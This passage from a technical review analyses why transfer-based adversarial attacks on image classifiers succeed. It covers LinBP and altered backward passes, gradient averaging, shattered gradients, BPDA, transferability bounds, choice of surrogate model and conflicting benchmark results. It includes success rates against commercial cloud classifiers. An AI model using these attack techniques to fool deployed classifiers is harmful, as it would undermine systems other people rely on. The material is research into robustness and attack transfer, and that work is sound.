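1.5 − 0.5s while s is below 0.11, and 1.1 + 3.1s above that

The change comes from unit 2, which becomes active at s = 0.11. LinBP's output returns to 1.5 at about s = 0.13 and overtakes the true gradient's at s = 0.25.

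The true gradient is accurate along its own direction, where no gate flips. Along the rejected direction, it implies that the output will keep falling at a rate of 0.5, but the output rises at a rate of 3.1 beyond 0.11. An attacker with a budget below 0.25 should still follow the true gradient.

LinBP's gradient, (−1.5, 3.1), is also inaccurate. It implies that the output will rise at a rate of 4.6 along its sign direction, which is 1.5 too high because LinBP includes a contribution from unit 3, which stays closed. LinBP still does better on long steps because its signs are correct over that distance, and sign-based attacks use only the signs.

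### Shattered gradients

A real network has many thousands of such kinks, and together they can make the gradient look random. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative wandered like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and neighbouring inputs had almost unrelated derivatives.

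The routes described in the first section contribute to the gradient only when every gate on them is open. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the gates in each layer are open for any one input and a quarter are open for both of any two inputs. A route that is open for one input therefore has a one-in-two chance per layer of being open for the other. With L layers, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections slow this decay because part of the gradient bypasses the gates. With them, the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ without batch normalization, or about 0.06 for ten layers, and falls only as 1/√L with batch normalization.

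The same counting applies to altered gradients. If LinBP keeps the gates in the first m layers and ignores the rest, only m layers can separate the two inputs, and the correlation rises to 1/2ᵐ. Ignoring the last five gates in a ten-layer network would raise it from 0.001 to 0.03. The skip gradient method also raises the correlation. Multiplying each residual branch's gradient by 0.5 raises it from 0.75 to 0.9 per block, and from 0.01 to 0.19 over the sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50. Noise reduction can therefore explain why the skip gradient method works even though it restores no gradient, which the truncation hypothesis could not explain.

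However, these figures come from an idealized model with two unrelated inputs. An image and its perturbed version share most of their gates, so their gradients should be much more alike. The analysis also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They did find the same pattern in the gradients of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the structure disappeared with depth in plain networks but remained visible at 50 layers in residual ones.

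A steady gradient is not necessarily useful. Gradients don't shatter at all in linear networks, but LinBP's transfer success fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues ignored most of VGG-19's ReLUs in the backward pass. The attacker has to remove the gradient variation that is irrelevant to the loss across the perturbation budget and keep the rest.

### Averaging the gradient over nearby images

A direct way to reduce the noise is to leave every derivative correct and average the gradient over several slightly different images. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this after hypothesizing that local roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer. In their account, two accurate models have broadly similar losses, but each has its own small fluctuations, and the true gradient mostly follows the surrogate's. Their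 variance-reduced attack adds Gaussian noise to the image m times and averages the m gradients:

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(x + ξᵢ, y)

Each ξᵢ is a fresh noise sample with standard deviation σ, usually 15/255. The attacker then uses the sign of G.

The averaged attack was compared with I-FGSM on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 15/255 and 100 gradient computations per image for each attack. I-FGSM used them for 100 steps, and the averaged attack used them for five steps with 20 noisy copies each.

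| Surrogate | Target | I-FGSM | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 47.7% | 71.1% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The difference in the number of steps could explain part of the gain, since long iterated attacks can overfit the surrogate. But averaging also helped in single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, where it raised FGSM's success from 71.6% to 90.0% with a ResNet-20 surrogate and a DenseNet target. Averaging left the surrogate and its gates unchanged, so noise in the true gradient evidently made the attack much less effective.

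Wu and colleagues also split the true gradient of a ResNet-34 into a part along the averaged gradient and a remainder perpendicular to it. For one image, a small move in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. Moving along the averaged gradient also easily fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not change its prediction. This result comes from a single image, but it fits the idea that the noise is specific to the surrogate. Over 5,000 images and two pairs of models, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's rose steadily with the number of copies averaged. Averaging uses no information about the target, so reducing noise can by itself bring two models' gradients closer together.

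Another argument against explaining transfer by resemblance alone is that resemblance is symmetric, but transfer often isn't. In a shorter attack with the same budget, I-FGSM examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. This could be because VGG-13 has a noisier gradient or because it is easier to fool, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

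Too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place, and too much biases the average towards the model's behaviour on distant images. The best noise level σ was about 15/255 for a ResNet-18 and 20/255 for a DenseNet-161, both comparable to the perturbation budget.

Averaging over noise changes the gradient less than LinBP does. In the three-unit network, it replaces each gate with the probability that the unit is open. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on each input, the averaged gradient is (0.45, 0.96), which has the same signs as the true gradient. The first entry turns negative only when the standard deviation exceeds about 0.73, even though LinBP's direction is already the better one for steps larger than 0.25. Random changes to a unit's inputs partly cancel, but an attack's changes add up, so an attack opens units that noise of the same size would rarely open.

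### Deliberately wrong derivatives in other fields

Using one function on the forward pass and another's derivative on the backward pass is much older than LinBP. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes a version for units that output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary backpropagation can't train the layers before it. The straight-through estimator, which the paper credits to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, treats the unit as the identity function on the backward pass, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The resulting gradient estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but this isn't guaranteed for more layers.

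*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) analyzes when a substitute derivative works, using a network with two linear layers, a binarized ReLU and Gaussian inputs. It proves that a well-chosen substitute derivative gives a vector that correlates positively with the true gradient of the expected loss, so moving against that vector lowers the loss. A badly chosen substitute derivative makes training unstable near some minima.

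*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) connects substitute derivatives to noise, much as Satkiewicz and colleagues do for softened derivatives. If random noise is added to the input of a hard threshold, the average output varies smoothly with the input, and the derivative of that average can serve as the substitute. For ReLU, ConBP's sigmoid gate corresponds to logistic noise in a unit's input.

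Attackers adopted the trick to defeat defences that hide useful gradients. These defences add a step before or inside the classifier whose derivative is missing or useless, such as rounding pixel values. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around them. The attacker runs the real layer on the forward pass, but on the backward pass uses the derivative of a differentiable function that closely approximates the layer. If the layer's output is close to its input, that function can be the identity. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this case as a simple application of straight-through estimation.

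A reviewer of the paper by Guo and colleagues pointed out that LinBP is an instance of BPDA in which the substitute is a more linear version of the surrogate. Both methods worked better when the substitute was used only in the backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that using BPDA's substitute in both passes was much less effective and in one case failed completely. Similarly, deleting ReLUs from both passes of VGG-19 without fine-tuning gave much weaker attacks than LinBP.

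But BPDA's usual justification doesn't cover LinBP. It applies to layers with no useful derivative, such as one that rounds its input, where almost any reasonable substitute is an improvement. ReLU already has a correct and informative derivative almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that BPDA often needs more iterations, because each step is slightly wrong. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) therefore uses BPDA as a diagnostic test, on the reasoning that it should not beat PGD with the full gradient unless something is obscuring that gradient. The full gradient always did better on the two images tested.

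By that standard, a LinBP attack that beats the true gradient on the surrogate itself would indicate that an undefended ReLU network partly obscures its gradient. Wu and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2018 from their averaging experiments, and described shattered gradients as a mild form of the gradient masking found in defended models.

### A convergence theorem for LinBP

Li and colleagues tried to prove that LinBP finds adversarial examples faster. They acknowledge a possible relation to straight-through estimation but say that it offers little insight into convergence, so they analysed a simplified network directly. It has one hidden layer of ReLUs,

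g(x) = V σ(Wx)

where all the weights in W and V are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. They stipulate that an optimal adversarial example x* exists, and define the loss as half the squared distance between the outputs at x and at x*:

L(x) = ½ ‖g(x) − g(x*)‖²

The attacker wants to reach x*, so here the attack lowers the loss by subtracting the gradient at each step. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix of gates at x. The true gradient is

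∇L = Wᵀ D(x) Vᵀ V (D(x)Wx − D(x*)Wx*)

and LinBP omits the first D(x), which comes from the backward pass. The gates inside the brackets belong to the forward pass and stay.

The next step is to average both vectors over the random weights. With d₂ hidden units and d₃ outputs, write c for d₂d₃/2, and let Θ be the angle between x and x* in radians. The averages are

True gradient: c(x − x*) + (c/π) · (Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) · sin Θ · x)

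LinBP: c(x − x*)

Subtracting LinBP's average gradient moves x straight towards x*. The true gradient has an extra term because units that are open at x* but closed at x contribute nothing to the gradient. This is the same problem as with unit 2 in the small network, averaged over many random units. When x and x* are perpendicular and have equal length, the extra term makes the average true gradient 40% shorter than LinBP's, and subtracting it moves x in a direction about 9 degrees off the straight line to x*.

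Theorem 1 states that after any number of steps t, LinBP's example is on average at least as close to x* as the one from the true gradient:

E‖x* − x̃ₜ‖₁ ≤ E‖x* − xₜ‖₁

Here x̃ₜ is LinBP's example, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all inputs. The theorem assumes that the entries of x* and of the starting point are Gaussian, with mean zero for the starting point, and that the step size η is "reasonably small". This means that the extra terms accumulated up to each step must be smaller, for every input, than the distance LinBP would still have to cover. Li and colleagues could not solve this condition for η, but they note that it holds more easily with few steps. It must fail for any input that starts close enough to its optimal value, since almost no distance remains.

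The proof also replaces the gradient at every step with its average over random networks. An attacker faces one fixed network, whose gradient can be far from that average, and the shattered gradients problem concerns this variation around the average. The theorem therefore supports the idea that closed units bias the true gradient, but it does not show whether LinBP reduces noise.

Trained weights are not random, and a real attacker aims for a region of misclassified images rather than a single optimal example. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 usually turns an image vector by only a few degrees, and at 5 degrees the extra term is less than 3% as large as the main one. So for perturbations of realistic size, the theorem's formula predicts almost no difference between the two gradients at the input. The angles could be larger in hidden layers, where small changes to many pixels add up,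 but the theorem doesn't cover a network deep enough for that.

Li and colleagues checked the result by simulation, using 100 inputs, 20 hidden units, 10 outputs and ten random draws of the weights and examples. Over 100 steps, LinBP got closer to x* than the true gradient did. Its gradient was also about 1.65 times as long as the true one, so longer steps alone could have produced its lead. But LinBP stayed ahead when they rescaled both gradients to the same length, and also when they equalized the largest entry instead. The direction therefore helped, at least in this setting. In most of the simulated examples, though, x* lay well outside the budget of 0.25, so the attacks could get closer to it but not reach it.

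Li and colleagues also proved that LinBP can speed up the training of a one-layer network's weights, and their simulations showed a speedup. Most of this advantage disappeared when they equalized the gradient lengths, unlike in the same check for attacks.

### White-box tests

If LinBP gives a better search direction, it should fool the surrogate itself in fewer steps. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PGD, steps of 1/255 and the best result from five restarts. The success rates on a ResNet-50 were:

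| Steps | True gradient, ε = 8/255 | LinBP, ε = 8/255 | True gradient, ε = 16/255 | LinBP, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.4% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 92.7% |
| 20 | 80.8% | 93.1% | 91.2% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

At 8/255, LinBP's lead shrinks from 19 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 100. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that attacks with either gradient succeeded every time after 500 steps. LinBP reaches high-loss images sooner, but the true gradient largely catches up. The result still contradicts the expectation that a substitute derivative can't beat the correct one on an undefended network. It doesn't show whether faster search also explains transfer, because the gradient came from the same network that was attacked.

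The gain varies between networks. With 10 steps at 8/255, LinBP added 23 points on a VGG-16 but only 5 on a DenseNet-161. On an adversarially trained Wide ResNet, it added 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.5 after 100. Adversarial training tends to smooth a network's loss, so under the noise explanation, the gain there should be small.

Li and colleagues then replaced the ResNet-50's ReLUs with SiLU, whose derivative has no jumps. With 10 steps at 16/255, LinBP raised success from 82.7% to 88.0%, a gain of 5 points, compared with 21 for the ReLU network. At 8/255 the gain was under 2 points, compared with 19. Most of LinBP's advantage on this architecture therefore seems to depend on the jumps in ReLU's derivative, although the two networks also have different weights. The remaining gain must have another source, perhaps that even a smooth derivative can change considerably over the length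 of an attack.

The attack in these tests may differ from standard PGD in a way that favours LinBP. Li and colleagues write that they normalized each step by its largest entry and argue that this rules out gradient length as an explanation. If they divided by the largest entry instead of taking signs, only the pixel value with the steepest gradient moved by the full 1/255. A gradient with more even entries would then move the image further in total, even if its direction were no better. The low baseline success rates are consistent with this reading, since sign-based attacks at 8/255 usually fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network almost every time. A comparison using signs alone would settle this.

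LinBP also helped with Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that halves its step size when progress stalls. On the ResNet-50 at 8/255, LinBP raised the success rate from 95.8% to 97.6%. Auto-PGD first halved its step size after an average of 23 iterations with LinBP and 26 with the true gradient, which Li and colleagues interpret as faster convergence.

### Reopening only the useful gates

ADV-ReLU, the method introduced in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, opens far fewer gates than LinBP. It reopens a closed gate only if raising the unit's output would raise the loss, and it favours units with a large gradient and an input close to zero. This corrects what the paper calls "wrong blocking". ADV-ReLU also closes a few open gates to correct the over-transmission described in the previous section. It usually changes the top 1% of eligible gates in each group.

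In the small network, unit 2 is eligible for reopening but unit 3 is not, because opening unit 3 would lower the output. Reopening unit 2 alone gives (−1, 2.1), which is the true gradient at points where unit 2 is open. This gradient has the same signs as LinBP's and correctly predicts that the output will rise at a rate of 3.1 once the unit opens.

The paper measures success by how small a perturbation the attacker needs. On ImageNet, ADV-ReLU reduced the average size of FGSM's perturbations by 18.7% for NASNet-Mobile and 16.3% for Inception-v3. The reductions for I-FGSM, which can change direction at each step, ranged from 1.0% to 6.9% across five networks. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, ADV-ReLU made the perturbations slightly larger on two of the five networks. The larger gains for FGSM fit the idea that the true gradient fails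 as a search direction mainly over long steps.

The best number of gates to reopen depended on the network. On a ResNet-101, reopening more than 0.5% of the eligible gates made the attack much worse. LinBP reopens all eligible gates in the layers it alters and still improves attacks, but those attacks use larger perturbation budgets and usually larger steps. ADV-ReLU's iterated attacks took steps of 0.001 and searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, so only units very close to opening could matter.

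ADV-ReLU also improved transfer from an Inception-ResNet-v2, raising I-FGSM's success rate against an Inception-v4 from 77.7% to 84.7%. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, it made almost no difference with I-FGSM (48.8% and 48.9%) but added about 5 points with MI-FGSM. These transfer tests used a perturbation budget of 0.3, nearly five times the usual 16/255, so they are weak evidence about perturbations too small to notice.

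## The case for agreement between models: gradient similarity and transfer bounds

The search explanation concerns only the surrogate, but a cleaner surrogate gradient helps an attack transfer only if it points in a direction that also raises the target's loss. With the three-unit network from the earlier sections as the surrogate, an FGSM attacker using the network's true gradient raises both inputs, while one using LinBP lowers the first and raises the second. If the target's gradient is (−0.2, 1), its loss rises at a rate of 0.8 for the first attacker and 1.2 for the second. If the gradient is (1, 0.2), the rates are 1.2 and −0.8. The surrogate is the same in both cases, so its properties alone cannot determine which attacker does better.

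### The first-order argument

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, expressed this idea as a formula. They defined the transferability of an attack as the target's loss on the perturbed input, then approximated that loss as linear. Write ∇Lₛ for the surrogate's gradient, ∇Lₜ for the target's and δ for the perturbation. The target's loss then changes by

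ΔLₜ ≈ δ · ∇Lₜ

Suppose the budget ε limits the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length. The attacker's best choice on the surrogate is a step of length ε along ∇Lₛ, which gives

ΔLₜ ≈ ε · ‖∇Lₜ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

The other factor, the size of the target's gradient, may help explain why transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. The gradient's size depends on which model is the target, while the cosine is the same in both directions.

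With a cap on each pixel, the attacker moves by ε · sign(∇Lₛ), and the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers depends on how much of the target's gradient lies in entries where the two models' signs agree. If those entries hold 60% of the total absolute gradient, the other 40% is subtracted, and the attacker keeps 20% of the white-box gain. Researchers usually report the cosine even for attacks that use signs, although it no longer exactly equals this fraction.

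Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the surrogate's loss at the attack point varies when they retrain it on a different sample of data. High variability suggests the attack has found a peak in the surrogate's loss that the target may not share. They tested classifiers ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were closer to the target's, and typically also from more strongly regularized surrogates, whose losses varied less.

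### Why smoothness enters the bounds

The linear approximation can fail over the distance an attack covers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *TRS* while designing a defensive ensemble of models that would not share adversarial examples. They showed that perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent sharing, because two jagged decision boundaries can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still run very close together. A perturbation that crosses one boundary will then usually cross the other.

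They therefore also limited how quickly the gradient can change. A model is β-smooth if, for any two inputs,

‖∇L(x₁, y) − ∇L(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The probability of transfer has a proven lower bound that rises with the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients, and a proven upper bound that rises with the largest. Making the models smoother (reducing β) tightens both bounds. Smoothness therefore makes transfer depend more closely on gradient similarity, but doesn't favour transfer in itself. Smooth models should share many adversarial examples if their gradients are similar and few if their gradients are perpendicular.

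Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to have dissimilar gradients classified no images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack with an ε of 0.01. Adding a smoothness penalty raised its accuracy to 50.5%. However, the penalty also shrinks each model's gradient, which makes the model harder to fool in general, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced transfer alone.

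### A lower bound for the attacker

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* adapts this theory to the choice of a surrogate. It defines model smoothness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over the data, so a smaller value means a smoother model. The bound replaces this average with σ̄, the largest value over the data. It measures gradient similarity by S, the smallest cosine between the gradients of the surrogate and target models at any image.

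The attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most ε, and the two models' error rates on clean images are rₛ and rₜ. Transfer here means that both models classify the original image correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. According to the proof in the appendix, its probability is at least

1 − α − rₛ − rₜ − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(cₛ − ε√(2 − 2S))] / (ε − cₜ)

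The constants cₛ and cₜ measure how far a perturbation must move along each model's gradient. For a given model and image, let m be the lowest loss that any wrong label has on the perturbed image, minus the true label's loss on the original. Then

cₛ = the minimum over images of (mₛ − σ̄ₛε²/2) / ‖∇Lₛ‖

cₜ = the maximum over images of (mₜ + σ̄ₜε²/2) / ‖∇Lₜ‖

To fool the surrogate, the perturbation must raise the true label's loss by at least mₛ. Curvature can contribute at most σ̄ₛε²/2 of that, so a successful attack must move at least cₛ along the surrogate's gradient to supply the rest. On the target, curvature might reduce the increase in loss, but moving cₜ along the target's gradient guarantees success even then.

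The term √(2 − 2S) is the distance between the surrogate's and target's gradients when each is scaled to length 1 and their cosine similarity is S. A perturbation of length at most ε that moves cₛ along the surrogate's gradient must therefore move at least cₛ − ε√(2 − 2S) along the target's. Greater similarity raises this minimum by reducing the amount subtracted. A smoother surrogate raises it by increasing cₛ, because curvature contributes less to fooling the surrogate and the perturbation must move farther along its gradient.

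The bound is too loose to predict actual success rates. In a very favourable case, neither model makes errors on clean images, the attack always fools the surrogate, cₛ equals ε and cₜ is zero. The bound then reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2S), which is positive only if S is above 0.5. Between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the measured cosine averaged only 0.141. Even if every image had that cosine, the bound would be about −0.31 and so guarantee nothing. Yet PGD examples from such ResNet-18s fooled the VGG-16 71.4% of the time at 8/255. The bound identifies quantities that should matter, but experiments are needed to check whether they do.

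A cosine of 0.141 is small but well above chance, since random directions among a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. Noise in the gradients could also keep the cosine low even if the models don't mostly disagree. If each gradient is the sum of a part that both models share and independent noise of the same size in each model, a cosine of 0.141 means that the noise is about two and a half times as large as the shared part. Removing only the surrogate's noise would then raise the cosine to 0.38 without making the models any more alike. The averaging experiments in the previous section showed this kind of increase, so higher gradient similarity can be a result of noise reduction as well as a competing explanation for better transfer.

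### Light and heavy adversarial training

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* takes its title from an earlier finding that adversarial training produces better surrogates when the perturbation budget is small, but not when it is large. The paper tests this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On both datasets, transfer rose and then fell as the budget grew.

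The same happened on commercial image classifiers. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded against Alibaba Cloud's service 18.6% of the time at 8/255. Adversarially training the surrogate with a Euclidean budget of 1 raised this to 35.0%, but a budget of 5 lowered it to 15.6%. At 16/255, the rates were 52.2% with the ordinary surrogate, 82.6% with a budget of 1, and 60.0% with a budget of 5.

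The explanation is that smoothness and gradient similarity, the two quantities in the bound, change at different rates as the training budget grows. If an image is at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term is zero, and the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε², where σ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Training against such perturbations therefore reduces the curvature. In the measurements, the eigenvalue fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary targets kept declining. A small budget therefore provides most of the smoothness with little loss of similarity, while increasing it further reduces similarity more and adds little smoothness.

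The paper hypothesizes that similarity falls because adversarial training changes the data distribution that the surrogate learns from. Other changes to the training data had the same effect. The cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG-16 fell from 0.141 to 0.035 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and to 0.047 with label smoothing, which moves a little of the true label's probability to the wrong classes.

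Label smoothing is the more informative case because it also made the surrogates smoother, yet PGD's success rate against VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to between 44% and 47%. A smoother surrogate can therefore transfer worse if its gradient agrees less with the target's. The drop depends partly on the attack. Mild label smoothing lowered the success rate of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, by only about five points, and the results varied widely between training runs.

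### Smoothness without similarity, and the reverse

Regularization can make a surrogate smoother without changing its training data. Input gradient regularization penalizes the size of the loss gradient, much as LRS-1 does, and Jacobian regularization does the same for the gradients of the class scores. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead minimizes the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, so that small changes to the trained network's weights raise its loss only slightly.

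The table gives the average cosine between a ResNet-18 trained in each way and an ordinary VGG-16, and PGD's success rate against VGG-16.

| Surrogate's training | Cosine | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Input gradient regularization | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Jacobian regularization | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularization | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

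Input gradient regularization left the cosine almost unchanged but raised success at 8/255 by nearly 22 points. Better agreement at the original image can't explain that gain, but better agreement at later steps of the attack might, since PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and the cosines were measured only at the start.

Surrogates trained with SAM were considerably less smooth than those trained with either input penalty, yet their attacks transferred better than those from input gradient regularization in almost every CIFAR-10 test. On ImageNette the order reversed. Against a DenseNet-121 at 8/255, for example, input gradient regularization succeeded 85.6% of the time and SAM 72.8%. Neither smoothness nor gradient similarity was enough to rank the surrogates on both datasets. Combining SAM with an input penalty generally gave the best transfer.

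It is unclear why SAM increases similarity. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* conjectures that attacking a SAM network resembles attacking an ensemble of networks with slightly different weights. If so, the higher similarity would again come from averaging away features peculiar to one model, but the averaging would be over weights instead of nearby images.

Across all the surrogates, similarity correlated more strongly than smoothness with the transfer success rate in 22 of 24 combinations of target and budget. Together, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variance in that rate. The surrogate's accuracy and white-box success rate predicted little, but both varied little because all the surrogates were accurate and easy to fool.

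At larger perturbation budgets, the correlation for similarity was weaker and the correlation for smoothness was stronger. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the first fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the second rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This makes sense if similarity measures whether an attack starts in the right direction and smoothness measures how long that direction stays right. Some of the change on CIFAR-10 may be a ceiling effect, because many surrogates fooled nearly every image at 16/255.

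### Undertrained surrogates

An attacker can also change both quantities by stopping training early. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and used copies saved throughout training as surrogates. Their conventional surrogate was the copy with the lowest validation loss, which came from epoch 80 or later. Attacks transferred best from much earlier copies, and the best epoch was nearly always the same for every target, so an attacker could find it without access to the hidden model.

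The table gives the accuracy that targets retained when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and ε was 0.05. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Target | I-FGSM, fully trained | I-FGSM, undertrained | MI-FGSM, fully trained | MI-FGSM, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained separately | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

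Gradient similarity rose sharply after epoch 30, when a scheduled learning-rate cut took effect, and transfer improved at the same point. For every pair of models, higher similarity went with lower target accuracy. But in many cases similarity then stayed high while transfer got worse, so a loss of agreement can't explain the decline.

Curvature is a better explanation. Miller and Vosoughi estimated it from differences between gradients at nearby points. For four of the five architectures, it reached a local minimum at the epoch whose attacks transferred best. The exception was MobileNetV2, which also gained little from undertraining on ImageNet, while the other four architectures improved.

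The momentum in MI-FGSM is meant to help attacks escape local peaks in the surrogate's loss, so its advantage over I-FGSM should be larger when the loss is more curved. The correlation between curvature and that advantage averaged 0.86 across the surrogates. A regression on similarity, its square, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variance in target accuracy. The very small p-values for these predictors probably overstate the evidence, because most of the data points are successive epochs of the same few training runs.

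Rising curvature could also explain why transfer from Guo and colleagues' LinS surrogate declined late in fine-tuning, but they did not measure it.

### Applying the theory to altered gradients

All these results concern surrogates attacked with their true gradients. LinBP, ConBP and BPA don't change the surrogate's function, so its error rate, its Hessian and its gradient similarity to any target stay the same. Yet these attacks can raise transfer between the same two models by tens of percentage points, which neither smoothness nor similarity, as the bound defines them, can explain.

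An altered gradient can affect the bound only through the perturbation it produces, which influences α, cₛ and cₜ. For BPA, α can even change in the wrong direction, because BPA's white-box success rate can be slightly lower than the true gradient's. cₜ may fall if the perturbation raises the target's probability for a wrong label, but the bound is supposed to explain that outcome.

The first-order formula is more useful here, because ΔLₜ ≈ δ · ∇Lₜ holds for any small perturbation, however it was produced. The relevant similarity is then the cosine between the altered gradient and the target's true gradient, which researchers can measure directly. The part of the proof about the target also still applies, because a large enough movement along the target's gradient guarantees success regardless of how the attacker chose the perturbation. The link through the surrogate's true gradient no longer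 helps, because the attacker does not follow that gradient.

Smoothness is harder to carry over, because an altered gradient may not be the gradient of any function. In a true gradient, the first entry must change with the second input at the same rate as the second entry changes with the first input. If the three-unit network's output f feeds into a loss L(f), LinBP's vector is L′(f) · (−1.5, 3.1). Near the input (1, 1), f rises at a rate of 1 with the first input and 0.5 with the second, so the two rates that should match are −0.75 · L″(f) and 3.1 · L″(f), which differ unless L″(f) is zero.

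With a single output, this mismatch affects only the vector's length, which sign-based attacks ignore. With several classes it can also affect the direction, because LinBP omits some ReLUs from the backward pass but uses class probabilities from the network that still has them. The resulting vector has no loss surface of its own and no Hessian in the usual sense. Researchers could still measure how quickly it changes between nearby images, because the inequality that Yang and colleagues used to define smoothness applies to any vector that varies with the image.

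*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* treats transferability as a property of the surrogate. It describes LinBP and BPA as complementary methods that restore truncated gradients, and leaves a framework covering both approaches to future work.

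## How large the gains are when methods are tested alike

The explanations in the previous sections rely on success rates that different teams measured with different models, step counts and code. For LinBP on VGG-19, two teams ran apparently identical tests and got very different results.

### The conflict over VGG-19

Both teams made adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 using PGD with an ε of 8/255, and both attacked the same five kinds of target.

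| Test | Gradient | Wide ResNet | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2020 | True | 74.9% | 61.0% |
| | LinBP | 95.4% | 84.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | True | 65.9% | 52.4% |
| | LinBP | 67.9% | 54.1% |
| | BPA | 74.4% | 59.1% |

LinBP added 23 points on average in the first test and less than two in the second. BPA performed best in the second test but transferred slightly less well than plain PGD in the first.

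Guo and colleagues normally ran 100 steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues give ten steps of 1.6/255 as their standard setting. Guo and colleagues also added fresh random noise at every step of PGD, which they had found helps transfer. These two differences could explain why the true gradient did nine points better in their test, but they are unlikely to explain the missing LinBP gain. LinBP's benefit doesn't depend on a long attack, since it raised the average on these targets from 35.6% to 49.2% with single-step FGSM and almost the same budget.

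Rescaling can't be responsible either, since VGG-19 has no residual branches to rescale.

The choice of layers is a more plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues ignored the eight ReLUs in the last two convolutional blocks. Wang and colleagues say which ReLUs they changed in ResNet-50 but not which they changed in VGG-19. When Zhang and colleagues tested LinBP on an ImageNet VGG-19, its gain depended heavily on this choice, so a poor choice could eliminate the gain.

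Wang and colleagues don't document other possible causes either. They don't say where their trained CIFAR-10 networks came from, whether they ran LinBP from its inventors' published code, or whether their VGG-19 had batch normalization, as the one in the 2020 test did. Running both teams' code on the same trained network would narrow down the cause.

The two teams agree much more closely on ResNet-50. On the five ImageNet targets they share, with PGD at 8/255, LinBP raised average success from 29.9% to 55.9% for Guo and colleagues and from 24.0% to 40.5% for Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues evidently had a version of LinBP that worked on ResNet-50, and it probably included the rescaling, because Zhang and colleagues found no gain without it at a similar budget. An appendix table in Wang and colleagues' paper leaves some doubt about the rescaling, however. The table is meant to compare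 LinBP with BPA when each changes only the derivatives of ReLU, but its LinBP figures are identical to those in the main results.

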